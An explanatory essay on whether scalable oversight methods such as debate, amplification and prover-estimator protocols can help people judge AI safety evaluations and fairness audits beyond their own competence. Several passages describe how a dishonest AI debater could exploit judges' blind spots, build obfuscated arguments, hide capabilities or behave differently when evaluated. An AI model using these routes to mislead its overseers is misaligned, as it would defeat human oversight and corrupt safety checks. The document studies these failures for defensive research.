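# Whether scalable oversight can extend safety evaluations and fairness audits beyond human competence

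## Why human competence limits safety evaluations and fairness audits

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as helping a stranger make a weapon. A fairness audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently in a way that is unfair by a stated standard. A typical audit checks whether lending software gives a woman a lower credit limit than a man with identical finances. Separate research communities developed the two tests, but both have the weakness of relying on human judgment at several stages.

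Safety evaluations and fairness audits depend on human judgment, and the people doing the judging may not be competent to do it. Language models now produce work that many of the people checking it could not have done themselves, and more of it than they could read. Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use AI to help people judge AI work that is too hard, too long or too specialised for them to check alone. Researchers developed these methods mainly for safety, and it is much less clear what they can do for fairness audits. The human decisions involved are easiest to see by following one safety evaluation and one fairness audit from start to finish.

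### A safety evaluation, decision by decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can give someone with no laboratory training expert-level help in making a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators first have to decide whom to compare the model's user with. They will find more danger if they choose a novice working alone than if they choose a novice who can use a search engine and a library.

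The evaluator next chooses the test cases and decides whether to run the model alone or with search tools, memory and software that lets it work through many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that results may depend substantially on this set-up. An evaluator who chooses a weak set-up will get reassuring results.

Someone has to label the model's answers as right or wrong. Multiple-choice answers can be marked against a key, but a person wrote the key. For open-ended laboratory advice, a virologist reads the answer and judges whether it would work, usually without trying it because that could be dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the manual version of this work, red teaming, a slow and expensive process in which researchers probe a model's limits.

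The last two decisions are the standard and the threshold. The standard defines "expert-level", for instance as the score of an average virologist or of a very good one. The threshold is the result at which somebody has to act. According to *The limits of black-box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, under both Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework the company runs evaluations, and a worrying result triggers a response such as stricter safeguards. People at the company decide where to set the threshold.

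Models have mostly passed safety evaluations by failing the task, which let developers argue that the models were unable to do harm. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted in the Transformer article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". When they fail, developers have to argue about the conditions under which a capable model operates, and people have to judge that argument too.

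### A fairness audit, decision by decision

Suppose an employer uses a language model to read résumés and recommend whom to interview, and an auditor wants to know whether it rejects one group more often than another. The auditor has to choose which groups to compare. Sex, race, age and disability are obvious choices, but a system can treat women and older applicants acceptably while treating older women badly.

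For test cases, an auditor can use real applicants or invent pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. The second method is cheap and popular. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, object that realistic counterfactual résumés would differ in more than the name. A woman as talented as a male applicant may have had a different career, which swapping the name does not reproduce.

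Getting reliable labels is even harder, because to find out whether the hiring assistant wrongly rejects people, the auditor needs to know who would have done the job well. Job performance is the natural label, but the record of it usually consists of managers' ratings, and applicants the employer turned away have no record at all. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* describes a health care model that predicted patients' spending as a stand-in for their need. Spending reflected unequal access to care, so the model's target did too. An auditor who scores the hiring assistant against managers' ratings likewise takes on whatever bias the managers had.

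Whether an assistant passes a fairness audit can depend on the standard used. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the assistant recommends 40 of the men and 30 of the women. It fails under demographic parity, which requires equal rates of recommendation. But if the labels mark exactly those 70 people as good workers, it passes under equalized odds, which compares error rates, because it made no mistakes about either sex. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues, using a hiring algorithm as its example, that such metrics conflict mathematically, so auditors must choose between them.

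Someone also sets the threshold, the gap at which the employer must act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the oversight of a hiring system among several people, who each need different training. A hiring manager decides for each applicant whether the AI's assessment is fit to use, a technician monitors whether the fairness metrics go critically out of bounds, and compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is really about fairness.

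### The dispute over who can judge what

The people who run safety evaluations seldom work with those who run fairness audits. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, which includes fairness research. Much of the dispute between the two fields is about attention. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, found that calls for the other side to give up public attention come overwhelmingly from ethics, though he mostly sympathizes with safety. The argument about human competence is separate and starts on the safety side.

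In the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2022) discusses both research on AI bias and research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want. The alignment worry, as she describes it, is that oversight methods become "more and more meaningless" for that purpose as systems grow more powerful. She also warns of disaster if people keep making systems smarter without a good way to audit or monitor them.

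Piper's claim covers oversight of every kind. She does not single out fairness audits by arguing that tools for checking credit scores and résumé filters will be useless on a system cleverer than its auditor, and she remarks that ethicists and alignment researchers often work on similar problems today. Anthis and colleagues do criticize current fairness tools specifically. They argue that a general-purpose model serves so many populations and uses that no fairness metric can hold across all of them, which would be a problem even with a fairly stupid model.

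Human competence limits safety evaluations as well as fairness audits, because a virologist marking answers about pathogens is a human judge just as an auditor is. ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, compares evaluating a model better than oneself to a student evaluating the teacher's solution, and the comparison fits any subject. According to Roytburg and Miller, accountability research in ethics and scalable oversight research in safety both "grapple with reliable human supervision of complex systems".

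Scalable oversight is the safety field's proposed way out. The term goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who used it for goals that are too expensive to check often during training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave it the more ambitious meaning of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. The main proposals are these:

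- **Decomposition** means splitting a hard question into smaller ones that a person can judge. **Amplification** turns this into a training method: developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person who has copies of the current model to help with the smaller questions. It comes from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.
- In **debate**, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it. The judge is a person or, in many experiments, a weaker AI model standing in for one.
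- **Recursive reward modelling** trains AI evaluators to help people supervise other models, and people supervise those evaluators with similar help. Leike and colleagues proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

In experiments that test these proposals, **consultancy** is a comparison condition in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, to a judge who may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to find out what the second debater adds. **Sandwiching**, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests oversight on tasks where the AI's skill lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts work with the AI, and the experimenters then score them against the experts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case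 of a frontier lab using the proposed protocols in production.

Critics respond that all of these methods still depend on human judgment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the hierarchy in recursive reward modelling as "ultimately grounded in human judgement" and notes that in debate a person still has to assess the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) starts from the concern that an advanced system may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases. This is called judge hacking, where a trained model wins verdicts through the judge's errors instead of by being right. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct, so their mathematical guarantees don't account for human error.

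The inventors of these methods acknowledged these limits. Christiano and colleagues write that the human must stay involved because nothing outside the process measures what a good answer is. What counts as good is defined only by how a person combines the answers to the smaller questions, which usually takes value judgments as well as facts. Irving and colleagues write that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

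Critics are right that scalable oversight still depends on human judgment, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. A novice at Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can see who won when two champions play the game out. Irving and colleagues use this example to explain what they hope debate will do. A method that ends in human judgment helps only if the final judgment is easier than the original one, which depends on why the person could not make the original judgment.

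### Four reasons a person may be unable to judge

People on both sides of the dispute tend to treat those reasons as one. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what change would enable the person to give a sound verdict.

| Why the person cannot judge | In the pathogen evaluation | In the hiring audit | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much material | Thousands of long transcripts, a few of which contain dangerous advice | Every group, job and country in which employers use the assistant | More hours, or a reliable way to choose what to read |
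| Hidden information | The developer keeps its training data private, or the model does worse under test than it could | The vendor withholds the model and its past decisions | Access |
| Missing skill | The evaluator cannot tell a working protocol from a plausible one | The auditor cannot tell a strong résumé from a weak one in a specialised trade | Training, or an expert |
| No agreed standard | How much extra help to an attacker is too much | Which fairness metric should apply | A decision by someone entitled to make it |

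Amodei and colleagues described the problem of **too much material** in 2016. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. Asking the office workers whether an object is theirs would settle each case without special competence, but nobody can ask about everything. Fairness audits have the same problem in a severe form because, as Anthis and colleagues point out, the work multiplies with each new population, use and sensitive attribute. Twenty uses, ten populations and five attributes already require a thousand audits, before counting combinations of attributes. Decomposition suits this problem because a person can handle each piece. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on how human overseers themselves could keep pace when AI systems write code and run experiments in bulk.

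**Hidden information** limits even a judge who has plenty of time and skill. Michael and colleagues deliberately hid information in their debate experiments. The judge had to answer a question about a short story after seeing only the snippets that the debaters chose to quote. In real audits, the developer often withholds information. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that outside evaluators often have limited access to proprietary data and the inner workings of models, even though they are well placed to notice problems that a company's own assumptions obscure.

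A model may also hide its capabilities from evaluators, and even an expert cannot grade an answer that the model did not give. Häggström discusses the possibility that an AI does this until it is strong enough not to need to, and calls it an increasingly difficult obstacle to evaluating frontier models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work on a milder version, in which models change their behaviour after recognising that they are being evaluated.

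**Missing skill** is what most people mean when they say a system is cleverer than its auditor. Even with the whole answer and plenty of time to read it, the auditor cannot find the flaw because, in the words of Irving and colleagues, it "is too subtle for the human to detect". Bowman and colleagues take an example from Cotra in which someone without medical training has to get only sound medical advice from a language model. The model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, but also a good deal of debunked research and uninformed social media posts.

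Limited human competence can also make the answer key wrong. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines an AI that detects cancer on a scan where no human can see it. Human labelers marked the scan clear, so the AI's correct diagnosis counts as a mistake and lowers its score. Checking whether the patient later became ill would correct the error. A safety evaluator using an answer key written by virologists could make the same error about a model that knows more than those virologists.

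Some evaluations are limited by **no agreed standard** rather than by a lack of competence. Two auditors with unlimited time, full access and every relevant skill may still disagree about whether an AI hiring assistant should recommend men and women at equal rates or have equal error rates for both. Anthis and colleagues mention a similar open question about whether image searches for "CEO" should show men and women equally or in the proportions found among actual chief executives. More information about chief executives will not answer it. Safety evaluations also contain such questions wherever someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, although the technical detail around the risk threshold makes them easier to overlook.

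Many questions are hard to judge for both this reason and the others. Irving and colleagues give the sample question "Should we interview Eve?", with her résumé and links to her past work attached. Debaters could help an uninformed judge see whether Eve can do the job, which is a factual question, but whether the employer should give weight to the obstacles she has overcome is a different kind of question.

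Julian Michael, who ran some of the main debate experiments, doubts that oversight methods extend to value-laden questions. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he rejects the argument that a truthful AI could simply tell people the right thing to do, saying that nobody has an oversight signal for such questions. People value different things, so a debater would need to know whose values count before it could pick the relevant arguments. People are also often wrong about what they want.

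The difficulty affects experiments on oversight methods as well as the methods themselves. Sandwiching works on medical advice because clinicians broadly agree about what good advice is, so experimenters can score non-experts against their judgment. No group of experts has comparable agreement on which fairness metric to choose, so experimenters have no standard for scoring non-experts.

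## Proofs about debate and what they leave to the human judge

Theorists who prove results about debate work without an answer key, counting whatever a human would answer to a small question as correct. They then ask how large a question a few of these answers can settle. The results are often surprisingly strong, but a debate can be no more reliable than the human answers it depends on.

### Settling a count of 1,024 by reading one transcript

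Suppose a developer has 1,024 transcripts of novices asking its model about pathogens, and wants to know how many contain dangerous advice that would work. The judge has time to read one. Two strong AIs, Alice and Bob, have read them all. The true number is 40, and Alice claims 39.

Bob disputes this, so Alice must split her count of 39 between the first 512 transcripts and the last 512. She says 21 and 18, but the true counts are 21 and 19. Her two numbers must add up to 39, so if the total is false, at least one of them must be false too. Bob picks the last 512. Alice splits her 18 into 9 and 9, but the true counts are 9 and 10, and Bob again picks the half she undercounted. Each round halves the number of transcripts in dispute. After ten rounds one transcript remains, which Alice calls harmless and Bob calls dangerous. The judge reads it and declares a winner.

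The judge has done ten small additions and read one transcript. If Alice had claimed the true total of 40, every number she gave would have been true, down to the final label, whichever halves Bob picked. She therefore does best by opening with the true total, as long as Bob plays well. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below a very large limit, where the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether one number is prime.

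Amplification reaches the same total without an opponent. A person asks one copy of the current model to count the first half and another copy to count the second, then adds the results. A model that could label one transcript learns to count two by imitating that person, then four, and 1,024 after ten rounds of training. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes amplification as automating and extending a person's baseline judgment, and debate as zooming in on one claim that is easy to verify. In amplification, unlike in debate, nobody has the job of pointing out a faulty piece, so every copy's mistakes go into the sum. If the copies mislabel one transcript in 100, the total contains about ten wrong labels.

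A judge also has to know when a debate has gone on long enough to decide. Irving and colleagues give the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who ruled after any of these remarks might have felt certain and been wrong, so the debate continues until one of the AIs gives up on changing the judge's mind. The AIs follow only one line of argument. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii halfway, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. This keeps debates short even when the full set of relevant arguments is far too large to show anyone.

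### When the last label is wrong

Suppose the judge isn't a virologist, and the last transcript in the halving debate contains a protocol with one unusual step that would work. The judge marks the transcript harmless, so Alice wins with her false total, and nothing in the debate reveals the mistake.

An honest debater can even lose. If the judge would misread ten of the 40 dangerous transcripts as harmless and Alice truthfully claims 40, Bob can win by steering the halving towards any one of those ten. The only total Alice can defend against every challenge is 30, the number the judge would have reached by reading all 1,024 transcripts alone. Debate between AIs that know the judge well greatly reduces how much the judge has to read, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

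How much this matters depends on the question. A developer told that the count is 30 instead of 40 would probably respond the same way. But if the question is whether any transcript contains dangerous advice, and only one does, mislabeling that one reverses the answer.

Fairness audits usually compare rates, which scattered errors distort little but errors in one direction can distort a lot. Suppose 1,024 people apply for a job, half of them women, and 200 of the men and 200 of the women would do it well. A hiring assistant recommends 180 (90%) of these good men and 160 (80%) of these good women. The judge is suspicious of career breaks and wrongly labels 20 of the 40 good women the assistant rejected as unsuitable for the job. By the judge's labels, the assistant recommended 160 of 180 good women, or 89%, so the gap nearly disappears even though the judge mislabelled only 2% of the applicants.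 A perfectly played debate about each count would confirm the judge's figures.

Debaters can go beyond the transcript or the file, though. Alice and Bob could debate whether the unusual step works, then whether an enzyme survives a certain temperature, until they reach a fact that the judge can look up. The research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the idea behind scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". Debate can therefore make up for a judge's missing skill when the question breaks down into facts that the judge can look up. Many technical questions probably do, but the question of whether a career break should count against an applicant does not.

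### How far debate reaches under ideal conditions

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve, to study which problems debate can solve. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm that never makes mistakes and gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

Working alone, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute, a class called P. If one AI may supply evidence, the judge can also settle questions in NP, whose answers are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. Letting an opponent reply extends the judge's reach another step, because the judge can now accept a claim when a strong opponent finds no good answer to it. Each further exchange adds a step. When the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a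 modest amount of memory and unlimited time. These include perfect play in a game of Go with a turn limit and an exact count over an exponentially large collection.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude more narrowly that, in principle, a supervised system could be limited by its own capacity and training rather than by its supervisor's weakness. They also note that their protocol for simulating a process step by step works only if the process involves no randomness, which rules out much of the real world.

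The argument depends most on the assumption of unlimited computing power. Bob could name the wrong half because he had read every transcript, which is easy when there are 1,024. If the number of transcripts doubles with every extra character in the question, then for a long enough question an honest Bob would need more time than any machine has, and a dishonest Alice could lie without being caught.

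### Human judgment as an oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dealt with this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by designing debates that an honest AI can win with a realistic amount of work. The debates are "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited effort, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

These proofs model human judgment as an oracle, which in computer science is a black box that answers a program's question in one step. Here the question is a piece of text and the answer is yes or no. Both debaters may consult the oracle, because a model trained on human writing can often predict what a person would say. Only the judge's queries take human time, because a real person has to answer them.

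Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, a debate can check the solution to any problem that a computer could solve in a reasonable time if it could ask a person for judgments along the way. The number of human judgments this takes does not grow with the length of the computation. In the simplest version, if the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, only a little more than it would take to solve the problem without a debate. Their motivating example is a long contract drafted by an AI. Every clause has to be right, because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but no developer could pay lawyers to read every training example in full. With the right debate, a person reads only a few sentences of each contract, however long it is.

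Complexity theorists have proved that a weak checker can verify the claims of a single, much more powerful prover. Those theorems fail once the computation may consult a black box such as human judgment. Competition between two provers restores the guarantee, which is why this approach needs two AIs.

The main limitation, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful human analysis, possibly very long, could have confirmed. The theorem therefore offers a way to save human effort on questions that people could settle with enough work. A contract meets this condition because lawyers could in principle go through every clause. An AI's accurate hunch that a protocol will work doesn't meet it if the AI can't turn the hunch into steps that a patient virologist would endorse.

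People also give different answers on different days, so the 2023 paper includes a version in which the oracle answers at random with some fixed probability. The honest debater then wins more often than not, and repeating the debate makes the result as reliable as desired. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the main theorem of this version in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. The definitions still require that the full human-guided computation would reach the right answer more than two thirds of the time. If the verdict depends on a question that splits judges evenly, such as whether equal recommendation rates or equal error rates are fairer, the computation gives each answer about half the time and the theorem doesn't apply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explicitly excludes such cases by leaving statements without a definite truth value out of its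 model.

In these proofs, people also act as judges only during training. Once the AI is in use, Alice's answer stands unless Bob objects, and no human gives a verdict. An auditor using such a system would be relying on judgments that somebody else made earlier, probably about different cases.

### How little of a debate the judge must read

Fixing the number of judgments does not determine how much of the debate the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single 0s or 1s) that a judge must read, from the transcript and the question together, to be sure of the right answer.

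Their method is a form of cross-examination, a technique that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano brought to debate in 2020. Alice writes down every step of a computation. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, Bob's pointer takes 20 bits to read. The judge then reads three more bits, one for the output Alice claimed and two for the step's inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation of size s, so doubling the computation adds one bit.

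Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read at least log n of them. For the 1,024 transcripts, with one bit for each label, the minimum is ten, which is also the number of halvings. More generally, for any question that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n. Letting the judge check at random doesn't help in the cases of most interest. It would be hard to find an explicit problem that needs even slightly more bits, because doing so would prove a higher lower bound on circuit size for such problems than the best one known when the paper appeared.

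These figures count only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write out all million steps, and both debaters again have unlimited computing power in the model. The 23 bits are also easy to read, because the judge only compares three binary digits with the rule for a logic gate, and the result leaves no room for reasonable disagreement. A human judge in a safety evaluation or a fairness audit would instead be reading a sentence about virology or somebody's career.

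### Arguments that nobody can refute

The halving debate also depended on Bob knowing which half was wrong. In 2020 Barnes described a case in which Bob wouldn't know, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument broken into so many steps that nobody can efficiently locate the faulty step.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a chain of 1,024 plausible steps. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false, perhaps because he has seen other evidence. He knows that at least one step must be wrong, but every step looks fine to him. If only one step is wrong and he guesses which half contains it at each of the ten halvings, he will find it in about one debate in 1,024. In the rest, the judge looks at a sound step and rules for Alice, who can win without knowing where the flaw is. The debate fails even though Bob is honest and just as capable as she is.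 This problem doesn't arise for the debaters in the 2018 work, which were assumed to have unlimited computing power.

According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the doubly-efficient protocols avoid this trap only for limited classes of problem. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers a broader class. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now puts a probability on each instead of having to find the false one. The debate continues with a sub-claim whose probability Alice disputes. The protocol works if the problem has a stable decomposition, which roughly means that small errors in the sub-claims don't change the answer to the main claim.

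Li and colleagues illustrate the stability condition with an AI that does social science research. Alice claims that a modelling assumption is justified because most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. There are 99 papers, and she counts 66 in favour. If the majority is in fact against her, her claims about at least 17 of the 66 must be false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If Alice had counted only 50 papers in favour, a single false claim would be enough to overturn her majority, and Bob's chance of finding it would fall to one in 50.

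Their new protocol lets Bob object to a claim like the one about 50 papers, and Alice loses if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that he can calculate from the structure of the argument. Alice breaks that sub-claim down in turn, and they repeat this until a human judges the last piece. Splitting each claim into 99 sub-claims, three levels deep, gives nearly a million pieces at the bottom. If each level is as stable as in the example with 66 papers, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, and 300 repetitions would catch it about 99% of the time.

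The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two other ways. First, honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while under the 2025 rules the strategy that defeats a dishonest prover could depend on how the prover cheats. Training for the simpler kind of equilibrium is also more stable in practice, according to Li and colleagues. Second, the guarantee holds for every question, where previously it held on average. This matters for safety evaluations, since a debater that is honest on all but a small fraction of questions could be dishonest on exactly the dangerous ones.

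Some of the claims evaluators want to make are more stable than others. "The hiring assistant's gap between men and women is one percentage point, and the limit is five" is fairly stable, because it would take many wrong labels to push the gap over the limit. If the gap were 4.9 points, a few wrong labels could do it. "None of these 1,024 transcripts contains dangerous advice" is as unstable as a claim can be, since one counterexample refutes it. If Bob can't recognise the dangerous transcript, he is back to one chance in 1,024. Safety evaluators make all-or-nothing claims like this more often than fairness auditors do, so this part of the theory fits fairness audits better than the field's origins would suggest. Li and colleagues consider the restriction to stable claims natural, and advise suspicion of any argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if one of them changed.

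Besides stability, Irving lists two other conditions in a comment thread: compactness and what he calls A-provability, which means that Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly. Without A-provability, he explains, one could rewrite any problem in an artificial mathematical form that always has plenty of independent evidence, and stability would hold automatically. Everyone must also agree at the outset on the rule that combines the sub-claims. If all 66 papers use the same dataset, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 66, and a majority vote overcounts them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI outputs may be especially prone to this problem because they come from shared weights and training data. An online version of the paper adds that existing protocols such as debate may fail for lack of a good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

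*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents protocols in which a single AI, with no opponent, convinces the judge about a computation that includes human judgments. According to Li and colleagues, one version requires the result to stay the same when a small fraction of the judgments are corrupted, which is a special case of their own stability condition. The other requires the judgments to follow a simple algebraic pattern, and it is hard to see why they would.

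It is unclear whether obfuscated arguments are common in practice. Irving says that scalable oversight experiments since the original work on the problem have lacked the statistical power to detect it. If so, a successful debate experiment is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

### Judges who make mistakes

All of these theorems assume that the judge's small judgments are right or, in the random version, right often enough. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asks what happens when they aren't. He represents the human as a function H that takes a question and returns possible answers with a probability for each, because people are inconsistent. The procedure M decides which questions to put to H and what to do with the answers. The claim to support is that M(H), the procedure together with its fallible people, is safe.

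M can reduce random error by querying a jury and taking the majority answer. If three jurors each mislabel a transcript 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority mislabels it only 2.8% of the time. A larger jury would be wrong even less often.

When most people in a jury pool share a mistake, a larger jury is more likely to get the answer wrong. Suppose 60% of the pool wrongly believe that a career break is a sign of a poor worker. A majority of three jurors will then give the wrong answer about 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 75% of the time. A jury that represented the whole population perfectly would be wrong every time. Fairness audits are particularly exposed to this problem because auditors are often looking for widely shared prejudices. Safety evaluations have the same problem wherever experts share a wrong assumption. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues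 warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight protocols, and experimenters have begun to measure how large those errors are.

One response is to assume that people are systematically wrong about only a small share of questions, ε, and to look for protocols that tolerate this. In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how to choose ε. The guarantee depends on ε, but the proof doesn't determine its value. Someone would have to measure it on questions with known answers, then hope that it carries over to questions without them.

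A small ε is also less reassuring than it looks, because the AIs in a debate choose the transcript. If the judge is wrong about 1% of transcripts, a randomly chosen transcript is unlikely to be among them, but a debater trained to win will learn to steer the dispute to one that is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* similarly argues that when AI agents do research for human reviewers, training pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those the reviewers are least likely to catch.

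*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a different method, in which the human chooses what to check at random. In its example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts, so she checks one randomly chosen requirement. The AI that wrote the schedule cannot steer her towards a requirement she is likely to misread. But if there are 1,024 requirements and one conflict, a single random check has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. In a debate, one check is enough because the opponent points to the conflict, but a dishonest debater can also point to a requirement the judge is likely to misread.

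More checks don't necessarily fix the problem either, because a tired or confused person can reject a true claim. Someone who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time will complete ten checks without a mistake about 82% of the time, but fifty only about 36% of the time. Using smaller checks helps only if each one becomes easier by enough to make up for the larger number. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

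### Whether the debaters can learn to play well

The proofs describe what happens once both debaters play well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that debate is meant to be a training method, but earlier theorists mostly ignored the training. A debater who knew exactly how the judge decides would also know the right answers, so it would have nothing to learn from training. In reality, the debaters start with only a rough idea of how the judge decides and have to learn the rest from verdicts.

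Lechner and colleagues model debate as a series of rounds. In each round, one AI proposes and defends an answer to a new question, and the other attacks it. Both AIs learn which way the judge ruled, but they are never shown the true answer. The researchers count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

In some constructed cases, two AIs that compete never learn the right answers, while two that cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating AIs choose the arguments that will teach them most about the judge instead of trying to win. This challenges the usual justification for debate, which rests on rivalry, but it doesn't show that competition generally fails.

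Their result about judge error is more worrying. For any constant d greater than 1, they construct a problem on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge misjudges k rounds, every learner makes at least on the order of d times k mistakes. If d is 10, twenty misjudged rounds could lead to something like two hundred mistakes. In ordinary machine learning from labels, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes plus an amount that grows much more slowly, so the learner's error rate eventually settles near that of the labels. With debate it may never do so. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close practical training comes to them. But they weaken the reassurance from the halving example, in which the debate reproduced the judge's own total and made things no worse.

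Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AIs' advantage over people will come from computing power. They think it is more likely to come from learning facts about the world that people haven't, citing the protein-structure model AlphaFold as an example. If they are right, the complexity results concern the wrong kind of advantage. A judge can check one step of a long calculation but has no comparable way to check a fact that no human knows, unless someone can run an experiment.

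### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether any of this can work

In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the text in *Transcript*. The two began by taking turns stating beliefs that the other might reject, raising or lowering a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky opened by saying that superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, is beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

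No theorem about debate could settle that dispute, because Yudkowsky's statement is about institutions. Someone has to pick the judges, decide what counts as a small question, notice when the judges share a blind spot, and act on verdicts that cost money. Even a flawless protocol would fail at a company that does these things badly.

Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation that works on the alignment of superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, today's models are less capable than superintelligence, so experiments on them can only approximate it, and Resolution plans to add mathematical models and scaled-down experiments. Resolution would consider it useful to show that one family of methods works against a particular obstacle and another fails, and it does not necessarily aim for a complete proof of safety.

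Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do better than theirs, up to a constant factor, on any question it covers. Theorists who want debate to cover less stable arguments will therefore need a more detailed account of how people judge, including where they go wrong, which complexity theory can't provide.

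## Statistical proofs for checking a developer's fairness and harm figures

The halving debate worked because Bob had read every transcript and knew which half of Alice's count was false. An auditor checking a developer's published figure usually has no such opponent to rely on. The developer has the staff and computing power, and it wants to pass. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives protocols that let the developer do most of the labelling without the auditor having to trust it. As in *How to Avoid Debate*, only one AI or company makes claims, and like the debate proofs, the paper counts human judgments separately from computation. Without an opponent, the protocols catch only figures that are wrong by a noticeable amount.

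The same protocols cover harm and fairness, because both kinds of figure can be calculated from how often yes-or-no rules hold. A harm rate needs one rule, "this output is harmful". Demographic parity needs four rates. If a hiring assistant recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the four are the shares of all applicants who are men (50%), recommended men (20%), women (50%) and recommended women (15%). Dividing each recommended share by the total share for that sex gives recommendation rates of 40% for men and 30% for women. Equalized odds needs eight rates, because the auditor compares the sexes separately among applicants who would do the job well and among those who wouldn't.

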